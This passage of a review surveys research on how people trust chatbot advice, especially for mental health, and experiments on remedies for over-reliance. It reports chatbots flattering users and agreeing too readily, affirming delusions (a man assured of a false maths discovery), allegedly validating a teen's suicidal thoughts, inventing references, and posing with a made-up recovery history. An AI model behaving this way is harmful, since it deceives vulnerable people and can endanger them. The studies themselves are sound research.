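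Other experiments suggest that people's ratings of advice may not predict what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

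Reasons may also have little effect on whether people accept personal advice. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, participants accepted advice on moral dilemmas no more readily when it came with reasons, whether they believed the adviser was a chatbot or a person. Bad reasons may still put people off. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. If personal advice works the same way, a plausible thinking display might raise ratings without changing many decisions. But these dilemmas were written by researchers, and people may be more open to persuasion when they need help with their own problems.

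Stanford (2026) summarises research, published in *Science*, on chatbots that agree too readily with people who describe conflicts with others. After such advice, people became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, yet they preferred the agreeable chatbot. People's preference for a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to whether its advice is good. The research examined the advice itself, not any thinking displayed with it.

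### An experiment that would fill the gap

To find out whether visible thinking makes people follow bad personal advice, researchers would have to vary the display and the quality of the advice independently. Participants would bring a real problem and receive either good or poor advice, after one of these displays:

- a plain "working" message that lasts as long as the other displays, to separate the effect of the text from that of the wait
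- emotionally supportive thinking
- a claim that the advice draws on expert evidence
- an accurate statement of how the chatbot produced the advice

The researchers would record what people decided to do as well as how they rated the chatbot. They would also ask what sources people thought the chatbot had used, which they could do without giving anyone bad advice. Adding just this question to a repeat of Cox and colleagues' experiment would show how many readers the claim of expertise misleads.

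Researchers would need a standard for judging the advice. Difficulty sleeping might be a suitable problem because specialists broadly agree on some of the advice for it. They generally tell people with insomnia to get up at a fixed time and to get out of bed if they can't sleep. Poor advice might be to go to bed much earlier and stay there. Clinicians could rate every suggestion beforehand, much as licensed professionals graded sample replies for Luettgau and colleagues.

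The experiment would have to be large. Suppose each person gets one piece of advice and about half would accept it with the plain message. Researchers would need nearly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 10 percentage points in acceptance of poor advice. With groups the size of Cox and colleagues', they could reliably detect only a rise of about 20 points or more. To test whether one display, compared with the plain message, raises acceptance of poor advice by 10 points more than acceptance of good advice, they would need four groups of nearly 800 people, or about 3,100 in total.

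Ethics would limit what the researchers could do. Luettgau and colleagues screened every reply and replaced any that a classifier flagged as harmful. They estimate that 22 participants would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. They also write that varying how serious people's problems were, or how much was at stake in the advice, would be "ethically very challenging". Giving people bad advice on purpose is even harder to justify, so the advice would have to be unhelpful rather than harmful, and the problems minor.

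The researchers would also have to correct the poor advice before participants left, to protect them. For that advice, the experiment could therefore measure only whether people intended to act on it, not whether they did. Telling participants in advance that some suggestions might be bad would make their consent more meaningful, but would also make them more careful than ordinary users. Asking people to judge advice for a fictional person would avoid most of the risk, but would remove the personal need that may make them accept it.

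Researchers could not responsibly include people in crisis in these experiments, or give poor advice to someone with a serious mental health condition, so evidence about how these groups read and use a chatbot's explanations has to come mainly from interviews, surveys and case reports.

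## Interviews, surveys and case reports on chatbots in mental health support

The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. The share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

Other surveys produced quite different figures. KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a survey of 507 adults conducted for George Mason University.

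| Survey | Use of chatbots or other AI tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | For emotional support or advice | 10% of adults |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | For mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% of adults |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | For mental health advice, at any time | 19% of people aged 12 to 21 |
| George Mason University, December 2025 | To help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 54% of adults |

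With 507 participants, the sampling error is about four points either way, too small to explain why the last figure is more than three times KFF's. The wording probably explains part of the gap. Someone who asks a chatbot to organise a busy week might say that it helps them manage stress but not call that mental health advice.

People turn to chatbots partly because of cost and access. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. HealthDay (2026) reports a survey in which 27% of recent users of AI for health information said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not afford one. People who use a chatbot because they can't see a professional have no easy way to check its advice with one.

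### Whether users trust and check what they read

In a KFF poll, 85% of people who had used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, although only 27% were very satisfied. Among these users, 62% trusted AI tools to give reliable mental health information, compared with 16% of people who had not used them for this. The poll can't show whether using AI made people trust it or whether people who already trusted it were more likely to try it. It included only 234 users, so each figure for this group could be off by about eight points.

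People may find a chatbot helpful without thinking it very accurate. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of adults use chatbots for some health purpose, and that 47% of these users find the information extremely or very helpful. But in an earlier survey, described in Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026), only 18% of people who got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, and 23% called it not too accurate or not accurate at all. Among frequent users, 45% called it highly accurate.

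How often people check the advice is harder to find out. KFF found that 42% of those who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a mental health professional. This is only a rough measure of how many checked the advice, because some may have discussed something else at the appointment, and others may have checked in a different way or had little to check, such as a breathing exercise. In McBain and colleagues' survey of young people, 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, so nobody else had a chance to correct a mistake.

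People are also becoming more confident that they can spot false information. In a May 2026 poll (KFF, 2026), 56% of adults were confident they could tell true from false health information from chatbots, as were 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly. In a 2024 KFF poll, 56% were *not* confident, though that question covered chatbots' information in general. Neither poll tested whether people could do it, and participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment were poor judges of their own success.

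These surveys describe reliance on chatbots' advice in general. None reports how many people open the displayed reasoning or whether it affects their trust.

### People with depression

Interviews give a better idea of why people believe what a chatbot tells them. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo, Rodriguez and Shi (2025) interviewed 17 Americans whom a clinician had diagnosed with depression. In sessions of about an hour, participants tried Zenny, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. They asked it for help with situations such as setting small goals, telling a friend about their depression or looking for a new therapist. The researchers left out crises to protect participants.

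Most participants liked the chatbot, Zenny. One described it as "having a peer support person in your pocket", and another valued being able to talk without the fear of judgement that she sometimes felt even with a therapist. A third said Zenny's advice reminded her not to be hard on herself when she had trouble finishing things she had planned. But several said it could not replace a person. One called it "half the puzzle", because depression is isolating and a chatbot can't worry about you as a friend can.

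Participants recognized poor advice when they had relevant experience. The chatbot Zenny told one to find a therapist through her insurer's website, which she had already tried with little success. It advised another to stay active, which was difficult because of fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain.

The most serious error occurred before the study, when one participant asked ChatGPT what share of people with borderline personality disorder die by suicide and it answered about 80%. The true share is far lower, and she suspected that ChatGPT had confused deaths with attempts. She had the disorder herself and recognised the mistake, but someone newly diagnosed might have believed the figure, with nobody there to correct it.

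Accurate information could also mislead patients. One woman learned from Zenny that doctors commonly prescribe her medication for bipolar disorder, a use her clinician had not mentioned. Doctors often prescribe such drugs for other conditions too, but a patient who didn't know this could easily assume that she had bipolar disorder or that her clinician had made a mistake.

Two participants' remarks bear on why people believe advice. One praised Zenny for "research based" information, although the published design describes no step for looking up research. This person seems to have inferred the research basis from the advice alone, whereas Cox and colleagues' participants had read a claim that the advice was based on evidence. Another participant said he would trust the chatbot more if it first asked about his values and struggles, "even if it is giving me the same generic advice". For him,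 feeling understood would make the same advice more believable.

### People with social anxiety

For *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 people in 2024, most aged 18 to 24, and interviewed 17 of them. The odds of reporting greater willingness to use a chatbot for social anxiety were about three times as high for people with severe or very severe symptoms as for people without symptoms. But 127 of the 159 had not used a chatbot for this purpose in the previous six months, so the survey mostly measured what people expected to do.

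In the interviews, people with severe symptoms tended to value the chatbot's warmth and patience, while people with milder symptoms worried more about accuracy. Wang and colleagues call trust based on warmth *emotional trust* and trust based on accuracy *cognitive trust*. The distinction is useful, although there were too few interviewees to establish a link to severity. If the link is real, the people who most need support may be the least concerned about whether the information is right.

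Some interviewees preferred chatbots after bad experiences with therapists. One called them "slightly better than a bad psychotherapist", saying that therapists had made assumptions about her instead of listening. Another rehearsed what to say before therapy sessions but felt no need to rehearse for a chatbot. These benefits matter for people who might otherwise talk to nobody, and they don't depend on the chatbot's information being accurate.

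One interviewee took the spinning "thinking" icon and the warm tone of the text as signs that the chatbot cared about them, which fits the finding that visible thinking raises empathy ratings. The interviewee also said that people are more inclined to believe someone they feel an emotional bond with, even if it is a chatbot.

Another interviewee wanted to know more about where a chatbot's advice came from. He said that when a person's advice fails, he can consider that person's history and experience, but he can't know what was behind a chatbot's failed suggestion. Displayed reasoning would solve this problem only if it accurately reflected how the chatbot arrived at the suggestion. Several other interviewees had tried to look up references from a chatbot and found that the chatbot had invented the references.

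In *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*, Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026) recommend that these chatbots let users understand the reasoning behind their advice. They based the checklist on 43 earlier studies but did not test whether showing the reasoning helps users judge the advice.

### People recovering from eating disorders

Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Voice*, tested something closer to a false explanation. They recruited 26 women with eating disorders from online support groups, and each woman used two chatbots for ten days apiece, in random order. Both ran on GPT-4 and offered similar coping strategies. WellnessBot spoke as an ordinary mentor, while RecoveryTeller claimed to have recovered from an eating disorder and introduced its suggestions with stories about that recovery. The researchers told participants beforehand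 that these experiences were simulated.

At the end, the women compared the two chatbots directly.

| | RecoveryTeller higher | WellnessBot higher | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Informational support | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Trust | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Overall preference | 9 | 13 | 4 |

Only the difference in bond was statistically significant. Many women felt closer to RecoveryTeller, but as a group they trusted it no more than they trusted WellnessBot, and slightly more of them preferred WellnessBot overall. People can therefore feel more understood by a chatbot without being more likely to believe its advice.

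Some participants separated emotional trust in the chatbot from belief in its information, but others did not. One woman relied on RecoveryTeller for comfort but trusted it less for expert information. Another said that feeling close to it gradually made her trust its information too. A third told the chatbot that its advice felt more genuine because it came from experience, and that this made her think she really needed to try it. A fourth trusted it less because it kept claiming to have been through exactly what she had. Since only some participants separated the two, the pattern should not be taken as a description of people with eating disorders in general.

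The chatbot's invented past gave users a reason to accept its advice, although the advice could not have come from events that never happened. Despite the warning, several women thought the stories were based on real recoveries, and one believed the developers had built the chatbot from data collected from people who had recovered. In fact, the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to play the part because they had no vetted collection of recovery stories. GPT-4 had presumably learned from some real accounts during its training, so the belief had some basis, but nobody could trace a particular story to a particular person.

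Women also said the stories made them feel less alone and less ashamed, and some came to see a relapse as a normal part of recovery. One had feared she would stay stuck in the cycle of relapse she saw in online communities, and RecoveryTeller's account made her think she might recover. But hearing from someone who had "already recovered" made another woman's own recovery seem further away.

The researchers read the conversations every day and saw no replies that encouraged self-harm. They left other misinformation uncorrected until the interviews to see how people dealt with it, but they don't report how often people believed it. The study shows how a false account of an adviser's past can make advice more convincing to some people, but it can't show whether anyone followed bad advice as a result.

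### How models respond to signs of illness

Researchers can test chatbots' replies without exposing vulnerable people to them. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues drew up standards from therapy guides used by medical institutions, then tested models including GPT-4o against those standards.

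The researchers first gave the models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked, for example, whether they would be willing to work closely with the person described. The answers showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. The researchers then gave the models statements that a client might make in therapy, some with signs of delusions or suicidal thoughts. The models sometimes went along with a delusion instead of gently questioning it, or answered a request without addressing the danger behind it. Larger and newer models had the same problems.

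The second test is more relevant to ordinary users, who seldom ask a chatbot whether it would work with someone who has schizophrenia. Moore and colleagues suspect that models encourage delusions because they are too ready to agree. A model that agrees with a false belief can also supply arguments for it, but the researchers did not assess those arguments separately from the agreement. The experiment involved no patients, so it measured how often replies fell short of a standard, not how often anyone was harmed.

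In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI set the standard itself and chose conversations on which its models tended to fail, so the result does not mean that ChatGPT goes wrong in 9% of all conversations about these subjects. Newer models have since replaced those used in both this test and Moore and colleagues'.

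### Case reports and lawsuits

The case most clearly connected to explanations is that of a Canadian man who came to believe, over about three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. The *New York Times* analysed the transcript in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025). He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and kept getting assurances that the discovery was real. He began to give up the belief after he described the idea to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be true.

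The transcript documents what ChatGPT told him but can't establish what he would have believed without the chatbot. He sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that the product's design had harmed him. In response to that suit and others filed with it, OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress, calm the conversation and direct people to real-world support.

He reasonably tried to check the answer, but this did not work because he asked the same system that had given it. A second chatbot was more useful here, although it could have made the same mistake.

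In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. In a complaint that includes quotations from his conversations, they allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November, arguing that the quotations lacked context, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about what the conversations contained, since a chatbot may recommend help many times and still respond dangerously at other moments, but that would not establish what caused the death.

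Companion chatbots, which play a character, have led to similar claims. Wang and colleagues cite a newspaper report on the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI, but say only that the death may be linked to the chatbot. His mother sued the company in 2024. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court made no finding on what caused the death.

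Doctors have also described harm from health information. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with a toxic substitute for three months. He arrived at hospital with paranoia and hallucinations, and recovered with treatment. The poisoning is well documented, but the doctors never saw his conversation. When they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it named the same substance without a specific health warning. This makes his account plausible, but it doesn't show what he asked or what reasons he read.

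These four cases concern what chatbots told people in their replies. In the Canadian case, the replies included justifications for a false belief. One complaint in the lawsuit over the 16-year-old's death is about how ChatGPT responded to his reasoning. None of the cases establishes that reading a trace or summary of a model's thinking harmed anyone.

### Why there is no rate of harm

To estimate how often chatbots cause harm, researchers would need to know how many people used them, how many of those users came to harm, and how many similar people would have come to harm anyway. Estimating the effect of explanations would require comparing users who received the same advice with and without reasons.

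Case reports and lawsuits cover only some of the people harmed by chatbots, because many never sue or see a doctor who writes about them. Court filings also leave out people whom a chatbot helped through a crisis. McBain and colleagues' survey implies that about 8.2 million young Americans had asked chatbots for mental health advice. In a group that large, some people will harm themselves whatever a chatbot tells them, and others may hold back because of something it told them.

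OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT endangers.

Surveys of symptoms also have trouble separating cause from effect. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, examined whether people who used AI more had more symptoms of depression. HMP Global Learning Network quotes them as saying the associations were "generally modest", though among people aged 45 to 64, daily users had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression. If 20% of the comparison group had such symptoms, 50% higher odds would mean that about 27% of daily users had them. AI use might worsen people's mood, or people who feel low might use AI more. The figures also cover all AI use, not just use for emotional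 support.

Public opinion is more negative than users' own accounts. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 36% of adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, 17% thought the opposite, and 33% were unsure. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than any other age group, were also more likely to think chatbots hurt (41%) than help (23%). Most respondents were judging the effect on other people, and news about deaths may have influenced them.

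The studies also don't establish how often chatbots help. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 92% of young users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but they couldn't know how they would have felt without it. Luettgau and colleagues, who had a comparison group, found no lasting benefit. Chatbots could still help someone who is awake and distressed at night with nobody to talk to, since relief that lasts a few hours would not show up in a survey weeks later.

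## Experiments on ways to improve reliance

In experiments, researchers have tried to help people judge a chatbot's answers by adding sources, having the chatbot express uncertainty, making people think before they accept an answer, giving them tools for checking, and paying them to be right. Most participants answered questions the researchers had set rather than their own.

A remedy that leads people to reject more wrong answers may just make them reject more answers, right or wrong. Suppose a warning makes people reject 15 more of every 100 wrong answers and 15 more of every 100 right ones. The warning improves their judgements only if the chatbot is wrong more than half the time. To be useful on a chatbot that is usually right, a remedy has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and many don't. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments that measured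 reliance against correct answers, counts seven positive effects, five negative ones and six cases with no explicit effect.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources let people check a chatbot's answer against something other than its own text. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of sources on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

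| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant. However, people who saw both sources and an explanation accepted nearly as many wrong answers as those who saw only the answer.

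Sources added about 11 seconds to the time people spent on right answers and 30 seconds on wrong ones. Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked, 24% if they had links but didn't click, and 20% if they had no links. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, they went along with Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. Invented references, which some of Wang and colleagues' interviewees had come across, might do harm by making an answer look better supported than it is.

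People seem to use links just as rarely in existing products. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references in every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. People were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

More precise citations may help. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that linked each claim about a dataset to the data behind it. In one experiment, all the chatbot's claims were correct, and people tended to rate them as more accurate when they had citations. In another, some claims were incorrect, and people seemed to rate those as less accurate when they had citations. Together these results would mean that citations helped people tell correct claims from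 incorrect ones, but they come from separate experiments, and people rated the claims without having to act on them.

Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. For example, Theta wrongly claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

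The evidence for this idea is weak. The contradictions arose by chance in the explanations for three questions, and people may have found those questions easier. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment couldn't show whether highlighting contradictions would also make people reject right answers. Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests that it might, since people rejected about twice as many right answers when the reasoning was flawed.

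### Admitting doubt in words

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, tested whether a chatbot should say when it is unsure. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and were free to search the internet. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw an AI's answers, four of which were right. The AI never expressed doubt to one of these groups. To the other two, it expressed doubt about half of its answers, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

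| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 52.0% |

The researchers had assigned the expressions of doubt at random, so the wording didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Any improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones therefore came from what people did after reading the wording. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. This group also accepted fewer wrong answers than the comparison group when the AI expressed no doubt. Seeing occasional doubt may have made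 them more careful throughout, although the researchers had not planned this analysis.

Overall, people who read first-person doubt answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% of those whose AI never expressed doubt. People who read the impersonal wording answered 68% correctly, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. In that group, doubt lowered acceptance of right answers by 12 points and of wrong ones by 15, so it mostly made people less willing to accept any answer. People without the AI did best, at 74%, but this AI was right only half the time.

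First-person doubt added no significant time overall, but it made people less inclined to use the system (2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3). It can also lead people to reject good advice. Hesitant sentences made Sun and colleagues' participants reject more answers that were apparently correct. Ideally, a chatbot would express doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong, which requires some measure of that likelihood.

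### Confidence scores and highlighted words

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can't identify every wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. It marks 80 of them as 90% certain, and 72 of those are right. It marks the other 20 as 50% certain, and 10 of those are right. A user who accepts only the 90% answers avoids 10 of the 18 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones. The user still accepts 8 wrong answers, because they have the same score as the 72 right ones. If the chatbot had marked all 18 wrong answers as 90% certain, the same user would have accepted all of them and rejected only right answers.

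Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

The confidence scores that language models give their own answers are also often too high. For *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), researchers asked models how confident they were in each of a question's four options. Only one option could be right, so the scores should have added up to 100%. When the researchers presented each option as the model's own answer, the average totals ran from about 198% to 315%, depending on how they measured confidence. When they presented the options as a user's answers, the totals were lower, at 135% to 243%.

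A single score also doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed displays on 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. Half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other groups saw a score for the whole response, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

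None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. Shading made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did fewer web searches and checked fewer links, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. Attaching a score to each step of displayed reasoning may therefore lead people to check less without making them more accurate.

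The shading may have failed because it shows how likely the model was to choose a particular word, while readers want to know whether the answer is correct. A model can split its probability between two good synonyms, or give a high probability to a false name. Cohen and colleagues had better results on visual puzzles when they showed the AI's probability for every option, but their groups saw answers from different AIs.

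### Making people think first

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept an answer, using designs called *cognitive forcing functions*. The term comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. The study analysed results from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

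The ordinary designs immediately showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation. One forcing design showed them only if people clicked a button, another asked people to decide first and then let them change their minds, and a third made people wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs, still below the 49% for people without AI.

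Across all the meals, people found the ingredient about equally often with ordinary designs (56%) and with forcing (57%), so they must have done slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right. Based on the published averages, their accuracy on those meals was roughly 72% with ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. This loss could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would do more harm than good when the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

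People also found the forcing designs more complex. The paper concludes that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. That was true of the complete decision, where only those people improved significantly when the AI was wrong. But at finding the ingredient to remove, people who enjoy such thinking less improved almost as much (from 9% to 26%, compared with 8% to 29%).

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested several ways to improve people's reliance on a language model. The 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The advice either was plain, ended with a reminder to verify it, had its uncertain words highlighted, or argued for an answer without stating it. The figures below cover only LSAT questions where the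 person and the AI had initially disagreed.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting lowered both rates by similar amounts, so it mainly made people follow the AI less. The reminder was the only remedy that significantly improved the ratio between the two rates. But that result only just reached significance (p = 0.04), was one of many comparisons, and rests on two questions. It did not recur with the jars. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people who see the same reminder under every reply may also stop noticing it.

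In the jar task, leaving out the final figure made people less likely to use both good and bad advice. The share who moved at all towards the AI's estimate fell from 91% to 67% when the advice would have helped, and from 85% to 57% when it wouldn't. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own first answer. All three remedies made the advice seem less helpful. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or ignored the AI than after they had made the right choice.

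A forcing question may work better if it directs people to a likely weakness. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI that first set out a plan, which is much like displayed reasoning. Asking people what the plan assumed reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to their mental load. People thought a question about what would happen if a step changed was more helpful, but it reduced over-reliance less. Asking both questions did not seem to help further.

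*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less. The 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

### Tools for checking

A chatbot can offer to check its own answers instead of prompting people to think. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people they were helping to test a health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. One group had no way to verify the answer, and another saw only an icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had to click a verification button to continue, and a fourth could choose whether to click it.

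McVerry reports that the icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had a choice clicked. The results from people who were required to click are better evidence that checking lowered trust, because people who choose to check may already be suspicious.

Every answer in this experiment was false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with some true answers to find out whether verification helps people tell true answers from false ones. They would also need to include cases where the tool is wrong, since a false confirmation could be more persuasive than the original answer.

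An optional tool may not reach the people who most need it. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to check its answers elsewhere. They also found that people who understood more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they did not check more often. Teaching people how chatbots fail might therefore help some of those who would not use an optional tool.

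### Paying people to be right

Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced over-reliance in their maze experiment by offering a larger bonus. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied another way to avoid wrong answers, declining to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong. They had the model reply briefly, so the results bear on AI advice more than on explanations.

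When people were not paid for accuracy, those without AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while those with AI declined between 1% and 6%. Those with AI were also right less often (9% of the time, compared with 28%), so the AI must have led some people to abandon answers they would have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

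In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. Among people with AI, payment raised the share of right answers from about 9% to 16%, closing roughly a third of the gap to the level without AI. Paid participants asked the AI for advice somewhat less often when they had the choice, but still declined at most 8% of the questions.

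In the experiment that reminded people of the payment at every question, participants with AI answered 16% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 8% and got the other 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of 6 cents a question, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

Because the advice was nearly always wrong, these experiments can't show whether payment helps people recognise bad advice or just makes them less willing to take any. They also can't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the AI were usually right, when answering would often be sensible.

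### Which remedies improve discrimination

The table shows each remedy's effect on how often people accepted right answers and wrong answers, in the experiments that tested both. The figures for first-person doubt and for thinking first are partly estimates from published averages.

| Remedy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Strength of the evidence for better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
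| Sources without an explanation | +6 points | −10 points | Fairly good, if the sources are accurate |
| First-person doubt about some answers | About +2 | About −15 | Moderate; the breakdown was exploratory |
| Reminder to verify | +5 | −12 | Weak; two questions, and no such gain on a second task |
| Thinking first, with the meals | About −5 | −16 | Moderate, but no gain in overall accuracy |
| Answer left unstated | −8 | −19 | Weak; little sign of it on a second task |
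| Uncertain words highlighted | −14 | −18 | Very weak |

The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and people have more room to change their behaviour when their acceptance rate starts near the middle of the scale. Still, with the two remedies that had the best results, sources and expressions of doubt, people could look up the answer elsewhere, and some did. Highlighted words and unstated answers gave people a reason to hesitate but no new evidence. Two-sided explanations seem to have a similar weakness, since they lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers compared with one-sided explanations.

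But access to outside evidence isn't always enough. Participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study also had links and a search tool, but the uncertainty displays didn't reliably make them more accurate.

### What might suit someone in distress

None of these experiments tested people in distress, so which remedies would suit them has to be inferred. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that much of the research on sources uses general knowledge questions, whereas people ask chatbots personal ones.

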